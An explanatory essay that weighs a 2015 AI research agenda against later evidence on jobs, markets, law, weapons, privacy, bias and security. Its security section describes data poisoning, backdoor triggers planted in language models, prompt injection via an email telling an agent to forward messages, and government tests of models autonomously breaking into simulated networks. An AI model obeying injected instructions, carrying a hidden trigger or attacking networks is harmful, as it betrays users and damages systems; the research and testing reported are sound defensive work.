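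Results also differ between countries. Studies reviewed in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) found declines among young workers in Sweden, but no statistically significant link in Germany once researchers allowed for remote work and the recession. The review also covers data from 110 economies, where advertisements for exposed jobs fell, but no more steeply for junior posts.

Their own experiment could isolate one cause, but it measured intentions instead of actual hiring. Between June and August 2026, managers at 1,435 German firms imagined that they needed more capacity for work usually done by beginners. Half read about standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, and the others read about tasks that call for judgement, such as complicated customer enquiries. Willingness to use AI in place of a new recruit was 0.54 points lower, on a five-point scale, for the tasks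 that call for judgement. Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced people. Expected cuts were most common at firms with falling revenue, 42% of which expected to hire fewer beginners because of AI, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Weak business may therefore explain some of the cuts that managers attribute to AI.

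The experiment supports Arntz and colleagues' criticism of the 2013 forecast, because the same junior post was easier or harder to replace depending on its tasks. There is fairly good evidence that young Americans have shifted away from occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. No study has shown that AI has raised unemployment across the economy.

### From faster work to finished products

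Productivity studies help explain why the effects are hard to see. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a field study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised average productivity, and novices gained far more than experienced staff. An employer could respond by hiring fewer novices, or by keeping the same number and offering more or better service.

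Speeding up one stage of the work can also fail to benefit customers. If AI lets programmers write code twice as fast, someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find people who want the product. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mostly leaves more work waiting to be finished. The speed at which AI completes a single task is therefore a poor guide to economic growth.

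*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that the jobs AI creates may also take longer to appear than the job losses. Its US data go back to 1978 and distinguish established firms from those that entered later. Groups of new firms kept about 80% of the jobs they started with, so they added lasting employment over time. A sample like ADP's main one, which includes only firms that existed throughout the period it covers, would miss jobs at new firms.

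### Finance, insurance and consumer markets

The agenda's second question was about markets where AI could learn to predict prices and people. Russell and colleagues expected the most disruption in complex markets that reward those who can navigate them, including finance, insurance and many consumer markets. Economists have studied this question less systematically than jobs. Even in finance, much current discussion is about entry-level employment, and the review of AI in finance warns that the ADP figures are not a forecast for banking or accounting.

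Better prediction could lead insurers to spread risk less among their customers. Suppose one customer has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and another has a 9% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each about $5,000, ignoring its costs. An insurer that can tell them apart charges $1,000 and $9,000. It pays out the same total in claims, but the second customer may no longer be able to afford cover.

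In the best-known study of consumer markets, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs were rewarded for profit, were not told to cooperate, and could not communicate. They still learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. Competition law usually looks for an agreement between firms, and here there was none. The simulation was far simpler than a real market, but later research on German petrol stations found that margins in towns with two competitors rose only when both had adopted pricing software.

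### Income, unemployment and unhappiness

Russell and colleagues listed many possible remedies, including changes to education, apprenticeships, public works, minimum wages, taxes and the social safety net. They also asked whether people could live well without work. Aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of modern Qatar did not need jobs for economic security, and they wanted to know what made such groups flourish or not.

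Two studies cited in the agenda suggest that losing a job affects people differently from not needing one. *Unhappiness and Unemployment* (Clark and Oswald, 1994) found that unemployed people in Britain had much worse mental well-being than people in work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German survey data to follow people into retirement, and found that those who had been unemployed became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one. If this explains the improvement, part of the harm of unemployment comes from a social norm, and money alone would not remove that harm.

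A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no requirement to work or look for work. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. Recipients worked slightly more and reported better well-being than a comparison group. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports on an American trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

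These trials counter the common objection that people would stop working if they had a guaranteed income, at least for modest payments that last a few years. They are less informative about the situation that interested Russell and colleagues. The recipients lived among people with jobs and could look for work themselves, so the trials could not show what happens to a society's norms when most people have no prospect of employment. The trials also did not address the cost of paying everyone. Giving $1,000 a month to some 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits.

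AI also poses a problem for education and apprenticeships, because beginners learn a trade partly by doing the routine tasks that managers in Rost and Stephany's experiment were most willing to give to AI. A firm that stops recruiting beginners saves money now but may lack experienced staff later. Even so, each firm has little reason to keep training beginners if it expects to hire people whom other firms have trained.

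### What GDP records

The agenda suggests that real GDP per person may misrepresent both the benefits and the harms of a heavily automated economy. GDP is the total market value of what an economy produces, and real GDP adjusts that total for price changes so that years can be compared.

Suppose that AI can provide a service that now costs $100, such as drafting a simple will, for $1. The buyer saves $99, and spending on wills falls by 99%. If statisticians recognise that the service is the same, they record a fall in price and no change in real output. If they treat the AI version as a different product, they may record a collapse in output even though no buyer is worse off.

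The person who used to draft the will loses $100 of income. If they move to other work of equal value, the economy still has the will and gains $100 of new work, less the $1 cost of the AI service. If they find no other work, their loss slightly exceeds the buyer's saving. GDP does not distinguish between buyers and sellers, so it cannot show who gained.

A lower price also attracts new buyers. Suppose 1,000 households bought the service at $100, and another 9,000 buy it when the price falls to $1. Each of these new buyers would have paid up to $20.

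| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Services sold | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total spending | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Output valued at the old price | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Output valued at the new price | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The original buyers save $99,000. The new buyers pay $9,000 for something worth $180,000 to them, a gain of $171,000. Buyers are therefore $270,000 better off, while spending has fallen by $90,000. Real output of this service rises tenfold at either price, but its contribution to total output depends heavily on which price statisticians use. At the old price, the extra 9,000 services add $900,000, five times what they are worth to the people who bought them. At the new price, they add only $9,000. The official US method averages the two approaches, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

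Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, tried to directly measure the benefits to users that market prices omit. They offered people money to give up a free online service and recorded how much they would accept. The median US Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month. Such figures also include some dependence, since a person may demand a high price to leave a network mainly because all their friends are on it.

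### When machines can do nearly all the work

The "short-term" label fits the evidence on young workers well, since firms already use the AI systems involved, but it fits the rest of the economic agenda less well. Frey and Osborne's forecast runs to about 2033, and the questions about aristocrats and Qatar make most sense if machines do most of the work. All four questions remain relevant as AI improves, but their answers may change completely.

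AI can raise wages while it does only some of a worker's tasks, then lower them once it can do the rest. Suppose a project consists of ten one-hour tasks and AI learns to do nine of them almost free. A worker who used to finish one project in ten hours can now finish ten, and if customers want that many, an hour of the worker's time becomes more valuable. Once AI can do the tenth task, no customer will pay a person more for it than the machine costs, so further progress pushes the wage down. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reached a similar result with a formal model, in which wages could rise indefinitely if some tasks always remained too complex for machines, but collapsed under full automation. Reassuring evidence from an economy where AI does some tasks is therefore a poor guide to one where it does nearly all of them.

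In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal defined transformative AI as AI that causes a sustained rise in productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Their agenda has nine themes: economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, relations between national economies, the flow of information, safety risks, human well-being, and the transition to transformative AI.

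Several later questions extend those in the 2015 agenda. The agenda asked which jobs would be automated first, and a later question is how people would earn an income if their labour had little market value. Retraining, a standard response to job losses in one industry, would help little if there were few jobs to retrain for. Taxes on wages could no longer pay for a basic income, so governments would have to tax capital or own some of it. The link between unemployment and unhappiness also raises the question of what would give life meaning if hardly anyone needed to work.

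Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal also raised themes absent from the economic part of the 2015 agenda. They asked who would hold power if a few organisations controlled the most productive systems, and how to weigh faster growth against the risk of a catastrophe. The long-term half of the agenda lacked these economic questions.

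## Legal and ethical questions

In the second part of the short-term agenda, on law and ethics, Russell and colleagues listed five topics: liability for autonomous vehicles, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional ethics of computer scientists. They raised questions about all five but proposed almost no answers. Legislatures have since answered some of these questions, and have also had to deal with a kind of AI that fits none of the five topics.

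### Liability for self-driving vehicles

The agenda joked that makers of safer self-driving cars might receive lawsuits instead of thank-you notes. The problem is real, because the families of people who die in crashes know whom to sue, while nobody can identify the people the safer cars saved. Russell and colleagues asked which legal framework would best secure the safety benefits, and whether AI needed its own body of law or could come under existing "cyberlaw" for software and the internet.

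Drivers and their insurers now pay most of the cost of crashes, but self-driving cars would shift much of it to manufacturers. Suppose a driver pays $1,000 a year to insure against crashes, and a self-driving car halves their cost. A manufacturer that pays the remaining $500 a year must add about $5,000 to the price of a car that lasts ten years. The owner saves $10,000 in premiums, so still comes out about $5,000 ahead. But if courts award three times as much against a company as against a driver, the manufacturer must add about $15,000, and the safer car costs the owner about $5,000 more overall.

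Victims also have difficulty proving negligence, which requires showing that someone was careless. When a car has learned its behaviour from examples, it is hard to say whose carelessness caused a crash, and most of the evidence is inside the manufacturer's software. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, noted that the European Parliament raised this difficulty in a 2017 resolution on robots that learn from their own experience.

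The European Union (EU) has dealt with liability for AI mainly through general product law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, as it was under the 1985 directive. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove fault.

The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes the changes. Software now counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it doesn't, presume that the product was defective until the company proves otherwise. A manufacturer can no longer escape liability because a defect appeared after the sale if the cause was a software update or the lack of a necessary safety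 update. Kociok's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) reports that Germany's draft law to implement the directive also covers digital services that a product needs, such as an autonomous vehicle's navigation service.

These rules make it easier to win compensation, but they do not settle what counts as a defect in a self-driving car. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people may reasonably expect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists a product's ability to keep learning after deployment among the factors courts will now consider. A car that halves deaths overall may still crash where a careful person would not. A court is likely to see the car as safe if it compares the car's whole record with that of human drivers, but as defective if it considers only that crash. How many lawsuits car makers lose will depend heavily on which approach judges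 prefer.

The new law will also apply unevenly. Cars already on the market stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial update may bring a product under the new ones. By June 2026 only Hungary had passed its national version. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

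The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in ordinary liability law, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 amid a wider debate about over-regulation. The product liability directive covers only claims by individuals for injury, damaged property or lost data. A company that loses money because of a faulty AI system, or a person unfairly denied a loan by one, must rely mainly on national law.

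Britain took a different approach to self-driving cars in 2018. The victim of a crash claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 about treating software in general as a product.

Russell and colleagues also mentioned the legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission in the United States, which Congress has not created. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a more modest plan that would establish the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and give it $300 million over three years. The centre would oversee developers of the most powerful models, not car makers.

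### Small risks and certain damage

Under "machine ethics", Russell and colleagues asked how a vehicle should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost. They also asked how to involve the public in such decisions, and whether to set national standards for them.

Suppose a crate falls off a lorry in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit the crate, which will cause $50,000 of damage but hurt nobody, or swerve, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a cyclist. One way to decide is to put a price on the risk. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety projects. One ten-thousandth of that is about $1,300, far less than $50,000, so by this method the car should swerve.

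Many people would object that the owner saves the money while the cyclist, who never agreed to the arrangement, bears the risk. If the same event happens 10,000 times across a fleet, owners save $500 million and one cyclist can be expected to die. Unlike a human driver, who makes such a choice once and in a fraction of a second, a manufacturer makes it in advance for every car it sells, and a claimant's lawyer may later obtain the calculation.

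Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires accident-avoidance systems to give the protection of human life the highest priority and forbids them to weigh one life against another by personal characteristics such as age. This rule is clear when the choice is between a certain death and damage to a car, but it is less helpful when the risk to life is small. If any risk to life, however tiny, outweighed any material cost, the car could never drive. Engineers still need to know what level of risk is low enough to accept, which a ranking of values does not specify.

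The Moral Machine, the best-known attempt to involve the public, has the same limitation. This website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected about 40 million answers to questions about whom a car should spare when a fatal crash is unavoidable. Its users chose between certain deaths, so their answers are of little help with the choice Russell and colleagues described, which vehicles face far more often.

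### Autonomous weapons and human control

Russell and colleagues asked whether lethal autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and how to define "autonomy" and "meaningful human control". They also asked whether such weapons would cause accidental wars or make governments less reluctant to fight.

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The operator may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A remotely flown drone is not autonomous if a person makes the targeting decisions. Because the definition depends on what a weapon does, an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

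Humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Software may be able to recognise a tank. It is much harder to program a system to judge whether destroying the tank justifies the likely deaths of people in the house beside it, because the answer depends on the tank's military value at that moment.

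Human control of weapons comes in degrees. A person "in the loop" must approve each strike, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. Neither arrangement guarantees meaningful control. An operator who receives 60 proposed targets an hour has one minute for each, too little to check the intelligence behind it. This system would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval, but probably not one that also requires enough time and information to refuse. An army that wants the weapon for its speed has a reason to oppose the stricter rule. Enforcement is also difficult, because a software update may turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous one without changing its appearance.

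The latest attempt to agree on rules for autonomous weapons ended without a binding agreement in Geneva on 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 member states and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a measure. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

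The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

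The expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, so governments are closer to agreement on what the rules might contain than on whether to make them binding. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, had backed a call for negotiations. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as many countries did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That would be quicker, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined the landmine treaty and might stay out of this one too.

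### Privacy under machine surveillance

Russell and colleagues asked how AI's ability to interpret data from cameras, phone lines and emails should affect the right to privacy. They thought society could make full use of AI and large data sets only if it also preserved privacy.

For a long time, people had some protection from surveillance because watching them took so much labor. A city with 1,000 cameras records 24,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all would take 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Facial recognition software can search the same video for one person. AI can also infer things people never disclosed, such as an illness or a religion, from records of where they go. Rules about collecting data do not fully address this, because each record may be lawful and harmless by itself.

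The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates many systems according to their use. Since February 2025 it has banned some practices, including the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person. Two further bans, concerning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, were introduced in 2026 and apply from 2 December of that year (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

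Other protections have been delayed. The Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in law enforcement, employment, education and credit. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were late. In the meantime, police forces can use many systems that the EU considers high-risk without meeting the new duties.

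### The duties of computer scientists

Russell and colleagues also asked what role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI. Their examples were panels, studies and statements of principle, such as the AAAI panel of 2009 and the Principles of Robotics from a British research council. All were voluntary. Programmers generally need no licence, so they can't lose the right to practise for misconduct as doctors can, and a code of ethics has little force if their employer ignores it. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the first people to learn that an AI system is dangerous usually work for the company that made it and may have promised not to discuss their work.

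Some legislators have begun to protect employees who report safety concerns. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars developers of "frontier" models (the models trained with the most computing power) from retaliating against safety staff who tell the authorities about a violation of the Act or a substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

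This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protection also gives safety staff a right to speak without requiring them to do so. The duty to report incidents falls on the company, which leaves open what an individual computer scientist owes the public.

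### Rules for general-purpose models

None of the five legal and ethical topics in the 2015 agenda covers a general-purpose system such as a large language model. A law on cars or weapons can start from the product's purpose, but a language model can draft a will, write malicious software or advise a patient, so nobody can list all its uses in advance.

The EU added separate rules for "general-purpose" AI models, which apply to the developer whatever the customer does with the model. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for these duties. Developers of models already on the market by then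 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepted on 1 August 2025, as the law firm Arendt recorded.

The July 2026 changes kept the 2025 starting date and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). As a result, the developer of a language model has had duties under the Act since 2025, while a company that builds recruitment software on that model has until December 2027 to meet most of its duties.

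### Six criteria and an Illinois law

Russell and colleagues suggested six criteria for judging a policy:

- whether anyone can verify compliance
- whether authorities can enforce it
- whether it reduces risk
- whether it avoids stifling desirable technology
- whether governments and others are likely to adopt it
- whether it can adapt as circumstances change

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" does not explain how to weigh its criteria for judging policies against one another. Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is a useful test case because its main duties are specific.

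Those duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. To count, the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

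Compliance with the Illinois law should be easier to verify than compliance with earlier state laws, because an independent third party must audit each company every year. New York requires only one audit, when a company first becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can see unredacted documents. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, can forbid note-taking, and can redact the report before state officials see it.

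The auditor mainly checks whether the company has met its obligations, including its promise to follow its own framework. The framework must cover ten topics, but the company sets its own thresholds for danger, so a company with lax thresholds could still pass. The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, which addresses a shortage of auditors but not the lack of a common standard.

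Enforcement under SB 315 is weaker. Only the state's attorney general can seek the main penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the audits. The federal draft bill of June 2026 would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single breach could cost $30 million within a month. SB 315 gives private citizens no new right to sue but preserves their rights under other laws.

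There is no evidence yet on whether the Act reduces risk, since the audits do not begin until 2028. It could reduce risk by requiring companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A company also violates the Act if it breaks its published framework. However, it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the Act does not set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

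The Act seems unlikely to stifle much useful technology. Developers whose models fall below the computing threshold have no duties under it, and smaller companies above the threshold have lighter duties. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent state laws are particularly costly for small businesses. His examples were online safety laws. The objection has less force against SB 315, which copies much of its approach from California and New York and exempts most small businesses.

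The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with such laws make up about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that these laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate the same models everywhere. Before the vote, lawmakers postponed the start of the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no right for citizens to sue. These changes weakened the bill but may have made it easier to pass.

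Companies must review their frameworks every year, which helps the rules adapt. From 2029, a state agency must also publish an annual report with any recommended changes to the Act. The thresholds are harder to change because the Illinois General Assembly wrote them into the Act. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the rules until the legislature changes the thresholds. A developer may instead comply with the Act by following equivalent federal rules, if those rules also require independent audits.

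Congress could also override the Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a federal bill would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

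### The omission of algorithmic bias

None of the six criteria concerns who bears the harm that remains under a policy. Similarly, the list of five law and ethics topics omits algorithmic bias, which is systematic unfairness by software towards a group of people. The short-term half of the agenda mentions race, class and gender only once, in its section on jobs, where Russell and colleagues wrote that automation might widen income inequality along those lines.

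Bias soon became a central subject of AI ethics. Critics can fairly say it was already visible, since researchers held a first workshop on fairness in machine learning in December 2014, a month before the open letter.

Bias is also a legal and ethical question, because better programming cannot always remove it. Suppose a lender's software assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 200 applicants in group A and 50 in group B would fail to repay a loan. In both groups, the software rejects 80% of those who would fail to repay, and 80% of the people it rejects would have failed to repay.

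| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail to repay | 200 | 50 |
| Rejected | 200 | 50 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 40 | 10 |
| Share of reliable applicants rejected | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 950 (about 1%) |

The software is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable measures, yet it is almost five times as likely to turn away a reliable applicant from group A as one from the other group. Unless the software predicts perfectly or the groups repay at the same rate, those two measures and the rejection rate for reliable applicants cannot all be equal across the groups. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters most, and this is partly a legal decision.

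Russell and colleagues wrote at the start that their examples "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list", and introduced the five topics with "for example". This is a good answer to anyone who claims that they thought bias unimportant, but a weaker defence of the agenda as a guide to research, because readers naturally take the examples as a sign of what matters most. The agenda's idea of validity, whether designers chose the right requirement for a system, could cover the lending case, but Russell and colleagues did not apply it to fairness between groups.

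Colorado passed a law in 2024 to regulate AI systems that make important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* contrasts this approach with laws like Illinois's SB 315, which cover only the largest developers and the most extreme harms. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Illinois enacted SB 315 less than two months later. Colorado's change is poor evidence that concern about extreme risks reduces concern about bias, since the state was also facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department.

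In Europe, efforts to correct bias can conflict with privacy. To check whether lending software treats ethnic groups differently, someone needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 changes to the AI Act give companies more scope to process such data to detect and correct bias. This may make decisions fairer for applicants, but it requires lenders to hold more information about them.

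## Security risks

Laws about what a car or a lending system may do assume that its operator controls it, and the security parts of the 2015 agenda deal with cases where that assumption fails. Russell and colleagues discussed three security problems. People can attack AI systems, and they can use AI to attack other computers, including ones that run no AI. The long-term half adds the third problem, that an AI system may do harm without an outside attacker.

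### Attacks on AI systems

Russell and colleagues expected attackers to have more targets as critical services came to depend on AI systems. Some of these attacks do not require breaking into the software. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) pointed out that an attacker could change a system's behaviour by manipulating its training data.

An attacker can get past a spam filter by corrupting its training data, which is called data poisoning. For example, a simple filter might block a message if users marked more than half of the earlier messages with the same phrase as spam. If users have marked 90 of 100 messages promising a "tax refund" as spam, the filter blocks the next one. But if an attacker then opens some accounts, sends them another 100 of these messages and marks every one as legitimate, only 90 of 200 messages, or 45%, count as spam, and the filter lets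 the next one through. The attacker could also change the input instead of the training data, for instance by writing "tax refünd", a phrase the filter has never seen.

A poisoned system can also behave normally until a particular word appears, so the developer's tests will miss the problem unless they include that word. In October 2025, research by Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, suggested that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. About 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models of very different sizes, although the trigger only made the models produce gibberish.

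Language models are also vulnerable because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as the same kind of text. If someone asks an AI agent to summarise their email, one message may contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger, and the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

### What verified software can prevent

Russell and colleagues placed much of their hope for security in formal proofs about software. They cited seL4, an operating system core that its developers had mathematically checked against a specification to guard against crashes and unsafe operations. They also cited two programmes run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. HACMS used formal methods to build highly reliable software tools. SAFE combined hardware and software to stop programs from misusing memory and to keep a fault in one part from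 spreading.

Such systems could prevent flaws like Heartbleed, which became public in 2014. An attacker could send a web server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it also returned whatever lay next to the message in its memory, which might include passwords. A rule that no program may read beyond its own data would have stopped this.

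Russell and colleagues also hoped to reduce flaws like the 2014 Bash bug. That bug let an attacker run commands by hiding them in text that Bash, a widely used program, should only have stored. Bash could run the commands without misusing memory, so a rule about memory would not have been enough. Its developers would have needed to specify which text Bash was allowed to execute.

A proof guarantees how a program will behave only if the proof's assumptions are true, and the spam filter was designed on the false assumption that users label messages honestly. Its code did exactly what the programmer intended, so proving the code correct would not have prevented the failure.

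Stolen passwords cause a similar problem. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes the latest annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, attacks on remote services, phishing, or misuse of valid accounts. Better code would help with the first two, but phishing relies on tricking a person, and an intruder with a valid password may not need a software flaw.

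### How AISI measures attacks that use AI

In 2015, Russell and colleagues thought it "probable" that attackers would use AI, and wrote in the long-term half of their agenda that AI-based cyberattacks "may be extremely effective". Most of the uses they described were defensive, such as detecting intrusions, analysing malicious software and finding exploitable flaws in code, but attackers can also use tools that find flaws. Their forecasts were correct but vague, and they did not indicate how quickly the danger would grow.

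AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes an attempt to measure that speed using tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. Each model could use at most 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task.

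In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply the time horizon by 8 and the faster one by about 34. Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The measurements become unreliable for the newest models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not show how much longer the tasks could get before the model failed. AISI's token limit also makes models look weaker than they are, but without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

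Skill at separate tasks does not prove that a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to combine many steps. AISI reported the first complete success in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the latest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Test | What the model faces | Results |
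|---|---|---|
| Expert-level single tasks | One isolated challenge at a time | No model succeeded before April 2025; Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026; a newer version: 6 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial systems | Mythos Preview: no success in April 2026; the newer version: 3 of 10 in May |
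| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 attempts, published in December 2026 |

### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its design. A model starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a series of weaknesses for models to find, but it did not do so in Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

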